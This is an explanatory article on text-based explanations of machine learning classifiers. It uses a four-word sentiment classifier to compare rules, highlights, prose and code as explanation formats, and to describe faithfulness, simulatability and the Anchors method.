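# Text-based explanations of machine learning classifiers

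## What it means to explain a classifier's decision

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a credit model sorts applicants by whether they are likely to repay. Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning, in which a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than by writing the rules by hand. The resulting model can be accurate even if the people who rely on it have no idea why it put a particular input in a particular class. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain these decisions. Many of its explanations are text, such as a rule, a passage with some of its words marked, a reworded input, a sentence, or a paragraph.

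Researchers have not fully agreed on what an explanation of a classifier's decision has to do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the reasons papers gave for wanting "interpretable" models and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. A modest starting point is the formula that someone explains something to someone, which Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) adopt in *Teach Me to Explain*. With a classifier, the thing to be explained is why an input has a particular class.

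### From input to class

A classifier first reduces the input to features, the properties that can make a difference to the outcome. It combines the features into a score, and it usually converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A threshold then settles the class. (With more than two classes there is normally one score for each, and the highest wins.)

Film reviews are a common testing ground. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, for instance, used 10,662 review excerpts with positive or negative labels. The example classifier below does the same job, but it is small enough to check by hand. Its only features are whether the words "great", "bad", "dull" and "not" occur in the review. Word order, repetition and every other word make no difference. The score s starts at 0 and changes as follows:

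| Present in the review | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| "great" | +2 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "dull" | −1 |
| both "not" and "bad" | +5 |

The probability that the review is positive is p = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the score. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and higher scores bring p closer to 1. The classifier labels the review positive if s is above 0 and negative otherwise.

For example, the review "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad" contains "dull" (−1), "bad" (−3) and the pair "not" and "bad" (+5), so s = −1 − 3 + 5 = 1. That gives p = 0.731, and the class is positive. Apart from the term for the pair, this is ordinary logistic regression. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

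The last row of the table lets "not" reverse "bad", but no row lets it reverse "great". The classifier therefore gives "The film is not great" a score of 2, the same as "The film is great", and wrongly labels it positive with p = 0.881. Real classifiers have worse faults of this sort. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. They did die less often in the training data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

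### The questions an explanation may answer

People who ask for an explanation do not all want the same thing. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that users ask about AI products and discussed it with 20 designers at IBM. Some of the questions concern the training data or the system's accuracy. Six concern the decisions themselves, and the example review has an answer to each:

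| Question | Answer for "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad" |
|---|---|
| Why this class? | "Not" together with "bad" added 5 points, and "bad" and "dull" took away only 4. |
| Why not the other class? | The points against the review fell short of the points for it by 1. |
| What change would give the other class? | Delete "not": the score drops to −4 and the class becomes negative. |
| What changes would leave the class as it is? | Delete "dull" (s = 2), or add "great" (s = 3). |
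| What if a certain word were different? | With "great" in place of "dull", s = 4 and the class is still positive. |
| How does the classifier work in general? | The scoring table. |

According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on findings from the social sciences, people always explain why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. With two classes there is only one alternative, so "why positive?" already means "why positive rather than negative?", which is why the first two answers are nearly the same. With twenty classes, the question is ambiguous until the person asking names the class they expected.

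An explanation that answers one of these questions may not help with another. When Liao and colleagues matched techniques with the questions, scores for the features of a single input answered only "why". A slightly different input with a different outcome also answered "why not" and showed what to change. Rules that approximate the whole model describe how it works in general. They can sometimes also answer questions about single inputs, though the approximation may fail for some of them.

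### Content, method and format

Two explanations that answer the same question about the same review can differ in content, method, and format, which are easy to confuse. The content is what the explanation claims about the classifier, the method is the procedure used to arrive at that claim, and the format is how the claim is presented to the reader.

The same content, found by the same method, can be presented in different formats. Suppose the claim is that "not" raised the score of the example review by 5. A simple way to find this out is to delete the word, run the classifier again and subtract the new score from the original. The result can be shown as "+5" above the word, as a sentence ("the word 'not' raised the score by 5"), or as two versions of the review with their scores, 1 and −4.

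The opposite also happens, and it is more misleading. Someone who reads the scoring table will write −3 above "bad". Someone who uses deletion will write +2, because removing "bad" also removes the 5 extra points for "not" with "bad", so the score falls from 1 to −1. Both people calculated correctly, but they measured different things and put the results in the same format. A reader who does not know the method cannot tell which of the two things a number measures.

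The literature has often not separated the method that derives an explanation from the format that presents it. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, distinguish deriving a "raw explanation", such as a set of importance scores, from presenting it to users. Yet among the 50 papers they surveyed, every one that derived importance scores presented them by highlighting the more important elements. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, deliberately separated the two steps. In their experiment, an attribution method picks out the influential parts of a passage, and then either a fixed template or a language model instructed to add nothing puts the selection into words. Liao and colleagues deliberately ignored whether an explanation was textual or visual when they matched techniques with questions.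 A study of text-based explanations cannot ignore that distinction, so the formats need their own classification.

### One decision or all of them

A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour on all inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the reasons for rejecting a loan application as an example of the first and the key features that govern galaxy formation as an example of the second. For the example classifier, "'not' with 'bad' outweighed the rest of this review" is a local explanation, and the scoring table is a global one. Of the 50 papers surveyed by Danilevsky and colleagues, 46 offered local explanations, partly because the survey focused on work that justifies predictions.

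A true local explanation can easily become false when it is read as a global one. In the example review, "not" raised the score, but the classifier doesn't treat "not" this way in general, since the word has no effect on a review without "bad".

The same model can provide both global and local explanations. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) gives the example of a shallow decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one input takes through it is a local one. A neighbouring path shows what would have changed the outcome.

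### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A decision tree needs no separate method to explain it, because its computation is the explanation. This kind of explanation is built-in, as is the list of points that the example classifier added up for a review. A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision, from a method or model that played no part in making it. For example, a language model might receive the review and the word "positive" and write a justification. LIME, a widely used technique, also produces post-hoc explanations. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the classifier's outputs on them and fits a simple linear model to the results.

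The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for models that are interpretable by design because, she says, their built-in explanations are more faithful. But such models can be hard to understand when they are large. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features, or an unwieldy list of rules, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. The example classifier is readable with four rows but would not be with forty thousand. The label "interpretable" can also be wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat it as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks that weights the parts of an input. Researchers had taken the weights for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

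Post-hoc methods mostly approximate the classifier's reasoning, so they leave something out. Liao and Varshney accept this but add that the loss matters more for some purposes than for others, since someone diagnosing a fault may need the exact chain of causes, while someone who only wants to predict the next output can manage with a rough rule.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

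Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision. "The 5 points for 'not' with 'bad' outweighed the 4 points lost" is a faithful explanation of the example decision. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. "The reviewer forgives a weak plot because the actors are good" is plausible but not faithful, since nothing in the classifier corresponds to actors or forgiveness. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse the two. They describe what may be the worst outcome, in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at that prediction.

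Anyone can check whether an explanation of the example classifier is faithful by comparing it with the scoring table. A large neural network has nothing comparable. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers therefore use indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and that these are especially contentious when the explanation is prose. Asking people to judge faithfulness doesn't solve the problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness, since an explanation that simplifies must lose some information, and they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

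Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the classifier's outputs. A reader who learns that "not" counts only alongside "bad" can predict, correctly, that "The film is not great" will come out positive, which hardly anyone would guess unaided. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to measure this with human subjects, who either predict the output for an input or work out what would change it. Hong and Roth write the measure as a difference:

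Δ = (prediction score with the explanation) − (prediction score without it).

A positive Δ means that the explanation helped. The test has to rule out label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the predicted class without showing how the classifier reached it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that some tests reward such leakage. Simulatability also has an older sense, which describes the model rather than the explanation. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, which is easy to do for the example classifier. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the term this way.

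There is dispute over how far successful prediction is evidence of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds its test on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. That principle is reasonable, but it does not follow that an explanation that helps an observer predict the model is faithful. Suppose a rule calls a review positive if it contains "great" without "bad", or "bad" with "not", and negative otherwise. This rule gives the example classifier's class for all 16 combinations of its four words, so a reader who knows it can always predict the class. But the classifier adds up points rather than applying this rule, and the rule does not show that one positive review may have p = 0.731 and another p = 0.982. Whether to call the rule faithful depends on whether "what produced the decision" means the pattern of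 outputs or the calculation behind them.

The fact that an explanation helps people in their work is even weaker evidence that it describes the classifier accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and would make better decisions, although the marks have nothing to do with how the classifier decides.

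### Which explanations would expose the defect?

The error with "not great" can be used to test any format of explanation. A local explanation of the review about the dull plot cannot reveal the error, however faithful it is, because that review does not contain "great". Even for a review that contains "not great", whether an explanation reveals the error depends largely on the question asked. If the question is why "The film is not great" is classified as positive, a faithful explanation is that "great" added 2 points. This is true and complete, and it looks sensible. The error comes from a term that the classifier lacks, so the reader has to notice that the explanation leaves out "not". If the question is what smallest change would make the review negative, a method may delete "great", which lowers the score to 0 and again leaves "not" unmentioned. Asking what happens if "not" is removed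 does reveal the error, because the score stays at 2.

An explanation in free prose can give a reason that played no part in the classifier's decision. For example, a language model asked to justify the class "positive" may write that the reviewer's criticism is mild. The scoring table and the rule for the 16 combinations both show the defect, since "not" appears in them only together with "bad", but a reader still has to think of trying them on "not great".

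## Text as a carrier of meaning, and natural language as one kind of text

A text explanation of the example classifier can be a copy of its scoring table, a typed rule, a coloured word in the review or a written sentence. Only the sentence is obviously natural language, meaning a language that people speak and write, such as English. The literature often blurs the difference between text and natural language. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that "textual explanation" and "natural language explanation" are both used for justifications in free prose, and that both terms have become overloaded.

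*A survey on XAI and natural language explanations* (Cambria, Malandri and colleagues, 2023) treats natural language as one kind of text. It reviews 70 papers from 2006 to 2021 and sorts the ways of presenting an explanation into graphics, images, reports and texts. An explanation counts as text if text conveys its main message, whether or not that text is in natural language. The main kinds of text are rules, word annotations (such as colour on words of the input) and natural language texts, meaning text in plain English or another human language. Decision trees count as graphics and decision tables as reports, so the same set of conditions can fall into different groups depending on how it is drawn.

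The survey's definitions do not quite fit this scheme. It defines rules as "simply a list of decision rules written in natural language", which would make every rule a natural language text. Yet it lists rules and text separately, both in the classification and in the table that maps the surveyed papers, which has a column for each. Elsewhere it says that rules are easy to understand, although they do not come from natural language generation, the branch of computing that turns data into sentences. This may be why rules are listed separately, in which case the two categories differ in how the text is produced rather than in its language. Word annotation raises a smaller problem. The survey describes it as conveying a message by highlighting or colouring part of a text, which seems to make the colour rather than the text the carrier of meaning.

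### Two rival classifications

Wiegreffe and Marasović divide explanations into highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations. A highlight selects parts of the input. A free-text explanation is prose that isn't limited to the words of the input. A structured explanation is also written in natural language, but under some constraint. In WorldTree, a collection of school science questions, the explanation of an answer is a chain of short facts (6.3 on average) that share words with one another and with the question. In other datasets, writers had to use phrases from the question and source passage, and could join them only with a small set of connecting expressions.

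Everything in this classification except highlights is therefore natural language, and the classification has no obvious place for a formula or a list of weights. This makes sense because Wiegreffe and Marasović were reviewing 65 datasets of explanations, most of them by human annotators, and people do not normally use coefficients to explain why a review is positive.

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used about 350 articles to identify five output formats for explanations: numerical, rules, textual, visual and mixed. They define "textual" as written or spoken statements in natural language. They class rules, which are more schematic and logical, as a separate format, and coloured words as visual, like a heat map on a photograph.

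*Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) based its explanations of a system that monitors dairy cows on this version. The textual format consisted of statements about the animals' health, and the rule-based format checked whether each cow's measurements lay in a healthy range. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) also separates rules from text and groups highlighted words with visual explanations.

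Applied to the review "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad", the three classifications come out like this:

| Explanation | Cambria and colleagues | Wiegreffe and Marasović | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review with "not" in colour | Text (word annotation) | Highlight | Visual |
| "If 'bad' and 'not' both occur, the class is positive" | Text (rule) | Structured, if in English | Rule |
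| A table of the four weights | Report | No clear place | Numerical |
| A sentence from a fixed template | Text (natural language) | Structured | Textual |
| A sentence of free prose | Text (natural language) | Free text | Textual |

Definitions of textual explanation agree that free prose counts, but they agree on little else. If a study finds that "textual" explanations work better than "visual" ones, it may have counted coloured words in either category.

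### Pointing and stating

Colouring a word can point a reader to it but cannot state a claim, as a sentence can. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two explanations for each of six product reviews, some genuine and some fake. One explanation was prose, which for a fake review listed reasons, such as the reviewer having bought the product both as a Christmas gift for a daughter and as a birthday gift for a son. The other was the review itself with influential words in green or red. Naveed and colleagues call the prose "propositional, symbolic" and the colouring "indexical, deictic". A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, whereas a deictic sign, like the word "this" or an outstretched finger, gets its meaning from whatever it points at.

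Colouring "daughter" and "son" would leave readers to work out what is wrong with the two words. Likewise, colouring "not" in the example review draws attention to the word but doesn't show whether it raised or lowered the score, by how much, or whether it would do the same in another review. A legend such as "green words raised the score" gives the direction of the effect, but the legend is itself a statement in English. Highlighting also can't mark something that is absent from the text. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention a dataset of online comments labelled for whether they contain a personal attack. If a comment contains none, the reason for its label is the absence of offensive content, so there is nothing to highlight.

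A prose explanation may be plausible without being faithful to the classifier. Naveed and colleagues instructed a language model to give reasons that ordinary shoppers would recognise. They did not try to reproduce the classifier's logic, so the contradiction about the gifts may have played no part in the classification.

### Hard cases

One way to test whether text carries an explanation's message is to paste the explanation into a plain text file, which keeps the characters but loses colour, layout and sound, and check whether the message is still there.

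Saving a review as plain text removes the colour that marks "not" as important, which supports Vilone and Longo's view that such highlighting is visual. But the colour is informative only because it lies on the word "not", which identifies the feature, and a reader who knows no English could do nothing with it. Plain text can also hold the line "important word: not", which contains nearly the same information, although it loses the word's position, which matters if the word occurs twice. A heat map on a photograph has no such replacement. That seems reason enough to classify word-level annotations as textual, as Cambria and colleagues do, while admitting that they are a hybrid.

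A list of feature weights such as "great +2, bad −3, dull −1, not with bad +5" is text, because a plain file can hold it without losing anything, but it is hardly natural language, as it consists of labels and numbers. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) mixes content and format. It lists feature weights and natural-language rationales as two different formats, then describes its own template-generated explanations as feature-based explanations in the form of natural-language rationales. The two descriptions are consistent if "feature-based" refers to the content and "natural-language" to the format.

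Program code is the clearest example of text that is not natural language. The whole example classifier fits into two lines, where `has` checks whether a word occurs in the review:

```
s = 2*has("great") - 3*has("bad") - has("dull") + 5*(has("not") and has("bad"))
label = "positive" if s > 0 else "negative"
```

Cambria and colleagues count code as textual in their introduction but omit it from their list of main kinds. A name such as `has` is an English word, but the programmer could replace it with `h` throughout the program without changing the results, because the program's definitions fix its meaning. Anybody with a computer can therefore settle a dispute about the code by running it.

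A logical axiom is similar, except that it is useful for what can be derived from it. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) asked models that classify images to justify their answers in several forms. The strictest was description logic, a family of formal languages for defining concepts. An explanation in this logic defines the classes in general and records facts about the individual case. For the example classifier, the definition would include the condition that any review containing both "bad" and "not" is positive, and the facts would be that this review contains both words. A reasoning program can then derive the class and confirm that the explanation is logically valid, but this does not show whether the classifier actually follows the definition.

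Cambria and colleagues ran into difficulty with rules written in English. "If a review contains 'bad' and 'not', it is positive" is both a rule and natural language, which is a problem only if the two are treated as mutually exclusive kinds of text. "Rule" describes the form of the claim, a condition with a class attached, and "natural language" describes what it is written in. Vilone and Longo give a rule in symbols that predicts a salary above $50,000 for people in the USA who are over 28 and at most 37 years old. Translating this rule into English, or back into symbols, does not change its meaning.

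Some natural-language rules have no equivalent formula. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a classifier made of a language model with natural-language rules in its instructions. The same rules direct the classifier and explain it. Suppose one rule were "if the reviewer regrets buying a ticket, answer 'negative'". No formula over the words of the review is equivalent to this rule, because someone or something has to read the review and judge whether it expresses regret. The English wording is part of such a classifier's mechanism, so the vagueness of "regrets" is present in the classifier as well as in its explanation.

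An edited input causes the opposite difficulty. "The plot is dull, but the acting is bad" is good English and loses nothing when saved as plain text, but it is a sentence about a film. It doesn't state the claim about the classifier, which is that the class would have been negative without "not". Readers infer that claim by comparing the original and edited reviews and their classes. The explanation is therefore made of natural language, but it demonstrates its message rather than stating it or quite pointing at it. The three classifications do not handle this well. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention such edits, but outside their three types, and suspect that for complex tasks they will be no easier to understand than highlights.

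A spoken explanation is natural language but not text, although Vilone and Longo call it textual. Strictly speaking, then, natural language overlaps with text rather than being a subset of it. In practice, a transcript preserves nearly everything except the tone of voice, so calling speech textual is harmless as long as nobody concludes that "textual" means "verbal".

### The argument for natural language

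Natural language is one of several options, but many researchers consider it the best. They argue, roughly, that explanations have to reach people without technical training, who understand ordinary language better than formulas, code or plots. They also hold that the explanation people understand best is the one that best conveys the model.

Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020) argue in *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models* that natural language is open to people with diverse backgrounds, requires no detailed knowledge of mathematics or engineering, and makes dialogue possible. They imagine someone asking why a bank's system rejected a loan application. The system replies that the predicted probability of default is 80%. When the applicant asks where the number comes from, the system explains that the average is 60%, and that having less than $50,000 and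 no job raised the applicant's probability. When the applicant asks what would help, it answers that with a job and another account the probability would fall to 30% and the applicant would get the loan. The applicant doesn't need to know what a coefficient is, and each answer contains only what the applicant wanted to know.

The audience also extends beyond loan applicants. Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, call such explanations key to articulating how AI systems behave, and have auditors and policymakers in mind. But for a technical reader, such as an engineer looking for the missing "not great" term, the scoring table would be more useful.

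The evidence that people do better with prose is suggestive but not very strong. Mariotti and colleagues report one experiment with a fracture-detecting model, in which medical readers found a textual explanation more trustworthy than a visual one. But these were not lay readers, and trusting an explanation is different from understanding it. The text also had a limited vocabulary and a fixed sentence length, so the result supports restricted English at least as much as free prose. Mariotti and colleagues warn that relying too much on human judgements could produce systems that are persuasive instead of transparent, because people like simplified explanations. This casts doubt on the inference that the explanation people understand best is also the one that best conveys the model.

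### Vagueness, ambiguity and context

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) challenge the same step in a different way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They study descriptions of neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. An earlier project used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, by the kinds of text that activate them. A neuron that is either active or inactive sorts text into two classes, so describing it is much like explaining a classifier.

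Huang and colleagues test a description by treating it as the name of a set of strings. The description is correct if the neuron is active on all strings in the set and on no others. They measure how close it comes using precision, the share of strings in the set that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of strings activating the neuron that are in the set. For 300 descriptions that GPT-4 itself had rated highly, precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50.

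Those numbers are bad, but they are not yet an objection to natural language. One neuron's description was "days of the week", but the neuron responded to "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" and not to "Thursday". The meaning of the description was clear, and the same description written in code would have been just as wrong.

The objection to natural language itself comes from descriptions that don't make clear which set they describe. One was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", where "specifically" may or may not rule out question marks. Another was "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves unclear whether 2000 and 2003 count, and Huang and colleagues had to add a footnote to say that they do. They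 attribute such problems to the vagueness, ambiguity and context dependence of natural language. These properties are useful in conversation because they let people say a lot in few words and adjust the meaning as they go.

The same explanation of the example classifier can differ in precision depending on how its words are interpreted. Take the explanation "the word 'not' changes the score if the review also contains a negative word". If "negative word" means only "bad", the explanation has a precision and recall of 1. If it includes "dull", the explanation also predicts an effect in "The film is not dull", where the score is −1 with or without "not". Of the three ways in which a review can contain "bad", "dull" or both, only the two with "bad" show an effect, so precision drops to 0.67. A reader can understand every word of the explanation and still make the wrong prediction about "not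 dull", so the best understood explanation does not necessarily convey the model best.

People usually resolve such a doubt by asking. Huang and colleagues thought the explanation methods of 2023 didn't allow this, and that it would be cumbersome in any case. The dialogue that Mariotti and colleagues imagine would let users ask. But if a language model wrote the explanation, its answer to "do you include 'dull'?" is another claim about the classifier that someone has to test.

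### What a stricter language would cost the reader

Huang and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to define a fragment of natural language that is less open to interpretation. The other is to use an existing formal language with exact rules of meaning, such as a programming language. They concede that readers would need special training for either, which would remove the main attraction of natural language.

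How much training readers need depends on the notation. In the study by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues, a separate language model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, rated how accessible each explanation was to non-experts on a scale from 1 to 5. Prose scored 4.95, a bare list of features 4.99, IF–THEN rules 4.92 and axioms 3.97. So structure alone does not seem to make explanations less accessible, and the comparison with lists and rules does not support the claim that ordinary prose is easiest to understand. The low score for axioms is harder to interpret because the models also wrote them badly. Axioms scored 2.97 for logical coherence, against 4.84 for prose. Average accuracy in classifying the images also fell, from 93.8% without explanations to 90.1% when the models produced axioms, although most of that drop came from one of the four models.

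In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that a stricter language needs little training. They designed a small language for describing the internal features of language models. Its basic elements are symbols, which match an exact string; lexemes, which match all forms of a word; and fields, which match a category of meaning. For example, `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". Other elements combine these or limit them to a context. The descriptions were about as accurate as prose and shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. They were also more stable. Given different text samples for the same feature, the describing model produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the prose methods.

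In a test with 24 AI experts, each participant read a description and wrote phrases that should or should not activate the feature. After a short introduction and one example, they did as well or better with the new language than with prose on 9 of 12 features, and they asked more questions about the prose. This is good evidence that specialists can learn such a notation quickly, but little evidence about loan applicants, who were the subject of the argument for natural language.

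The notation also left some vagueness. A field still contains an English word, and the boundaries of that word's meaning are uncertain. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a feature that responds to the names of famous musicians. A reader would reasonably expect it to respond to "guitarist" too. In other cases the notation was too terse. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote just "Monday", which barely activated the feature. The wordier English description led them to write whole phrases, which activated it more strongly. Code avoids vagueness for the example classifier only because that classifier's features are exact words. For a classifier that responds to sarcasm, a programmer would have to define sarcasm first.

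Restricted English looks like the easier compromise, and for some tasks people use it without being asked. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a dataset called e-SNLI, in which annotators explained how one sentence relates to another. Its creators discarded explanations that fitted any of 56 templates, which they considered uninformative. The remaining explanations still largely followed 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović advise designers to accept such structure where it occurs naturally.

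But readers can misunderstand restricted English without realizing it, whereas people who cannot read code know that they cannot. Suppose developers agree that "specifically" always means "only". The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" then has a single meaning, but nothing in the wording shows that a convention applies. A reader who has not learned the convention will read the description as ordinary English.

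## Rules

A rule assigns a class to texts that meet one or more conditions, as in "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', it is positive". This rule doesn't cover reviews that lack one of the words, so describing a whole classifier usually takes several rules. How well readers understand the combined rules depends partly on whether they come in a fixed order.

### Lists and sets

A decision list is an ordered sequence of rules. The first rule whose conditions an input meets settles its class, and the later rules no longer matter. This list gives the example classifier's class for every possible review:

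1. If "not" and "bad" both occur, the review is positive.
2. Otherwise, if "bad" occurs, it is negative.
3. Otherwise, if "great" occurs, it is positive.
4. Otherwise, it is negative.

Line 3 applies only to reviews that contain "great" but not "bad", because line 2 already classifies reviews with "bad" as negative. For example, "The acting is great and the plot is bad" is negative under line 2 (its score is −1), so line 3 is never applied to it.

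A decision set is an unordered collection of rules. Each rule has to hold by itself, so it must state any conditions that a decision list would imply with "otherwise". The earlier rule that matched the example classifier on all 16 combinations of its words is a small decision set, with two rules for the positive class ("bad" with "not", and "great" without "bad") and a default class, negative, for all other reviews. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) also adds a tie-break for inputs that meet the conditions of rules with different classes.

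In a user study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions about a model 17% more accurately and 22% faster with a decision set than with a decision list. When they had to describe a class in their own words, they were three times as accurate with a set and used 74% fewer words. The researchers noticed that this was because people tended to forget the "otherwise" between a list's rules and described both kinds of model as loose collections of conditions, which is correct only for a set. Sets do not remove the problem entirely, because the default class or the tie-break still decided between 14% and 22% of cases in the study's data. In the example, the default decides 8 of the 16 combinations of words.

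### Rules that are the classifier, and rules that imitate one

A list or set of rules can be the classifier itself. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with a short list that predicts whether Titanic passengers survived. Adult men had a 21% chance of survival; otherwise, third-class passengers had 44%; otherwise, first-class passengers had 96%; and everyone else had 88%. Each rule applies only to passengers not covered by the earlier ones, so reading the first-class rule alone would give an adult man in first class a 96% chance instead of 21%.

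Their main application was predicting strokes in 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. From 4,148 possible factors, a program collected every condition, or pair of conditions, that applied to at least 10% of the patients. It then searched for a good ordered list of a few of them, favouring short lists. One resulting list has seven lines. The first gives patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side a 58.9% risk of stroke within a year, and the last gives an 8.7% risk to anyone the earlier lines don't cover.

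Letham and colleagues compared models by how often each ranked a patient who had a stroke above one who did not. The lists scored 0.756 on average, and CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already used, scored 0.721. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read, scored 0.774, so the lists were only slightly less accurate on this task. Combining many lists raised the score to 0.775, but the combination was no longer readable.

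A rule list that is itself the classifier always describes it correctly. Finding the reason for one decision may still take some work, so *No silver bullet* argues that even decision trees, lists and sets need explaining. For example, "The film is dull" reaches line 4 of the example list because it has no "not" with "bad", no "bad" and no "great". To explain this decision, a reader has to notice that the first condition is redundant, since a review without "bad" cannot contain "not" with "bad".

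Other rules approximate a classifier that works differently. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, fit a small number of compact decision sets to the outputs of any classifier, balancing closeness to the original against ease of reading. Any of these rules may therefore be wrong about the classifier. The four-line list above is an unusually good approximation because it gives the same class as the example classifier on every input.

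Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) object in *Anchors* that simple models cannot fully imitate complex ones, and that readers don't know where the imitation fails. They also don't think classifiers made of readable rules are a realistic alternative for text, where the number of possible features is enormous. They propose explaining one decision at a time.

### How Anchors finds a local rule

A local rule explains one decision and implies nothing about inputs that don't meet its conditions. An anchor is a local rule whose conditions are almost always enough for the classifier to predict the same class, even if the rest of the input changes. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a neural network classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

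The search begins with an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and forms candidates by adding one condition. For text, a condition requires a particular word from the input to be present. The candidates for "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad" include "the" and "plot" as well as "dull", "not" and "bad".

To assess a candidate, the program makes altered copies of the input. The candidate's words stay, while other words may change. It runs the classifier on the copies and counts how many keep the original class. If x is the original input, z an altered copy, f the classifier and A the rule, then

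precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A), where z is a copy in which any word may change.

A rule that fixes every word of the input has a precision of 100%, but it applies to almost no other inputs. Anchors therefore searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

Running a large classifier takes time, so the program samples more for some candidates than for others. It keeps a range of plausible precisions for each candidate. It draws new samples for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and for whichever other candidate's range extends highest, until it can tell the two apart well enough. It then keeps the ten best candidates, extends each by another word, and repeats. This method, called beam search, keeps several candidates because a search that kept only one could not recover from a bad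 first word. A rule qualifies when the program is 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least the threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95.

Three ways of altering the review about the dull plot give these values:

| Rule for "positive" | Coverage, each word present half the time | Precision, other words present half the time | Precision, other words present a tenth of the time | Precision, only deleting words of this review, half the time |
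|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 50% | 75% | 19% | 50% |
| "bad" | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| "dull" | 50% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| "not" and "bad" | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the other words are present half the time, "not" is the best single word, but its precision of 75% is below the threshold. Adding "bad" raises the precision to 100%, because any review with both words has a score of at least 1. The search stops there, and the anchor has a coverage of 25%.

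The precision of "not" falls from 75% to 19% when the other words become rarer, even though the classifier is the same. A review with "not" is positive only if it also contains "great" or "bad". If each of these words is present a tenth of the time, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Precision therefore depends on how the inputs are altered as well as on the rule, and the figure means little to a reader who knows only the rule. The rule "not and bad" is safe because it holds however the other words are altered.

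The last column of the table is closest to what users of the software get. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) found that the published program differs from the 2018 description. In the description, the program replaces words with similar words of the same grammatical type, so "great" might replace "dull". By default, the published program replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder for an unknown word, with probability one half. Its altered copies therefore contain "great" only if the original review did. It also looks for the shortest qualifying rule instead of the one with the highest coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation.

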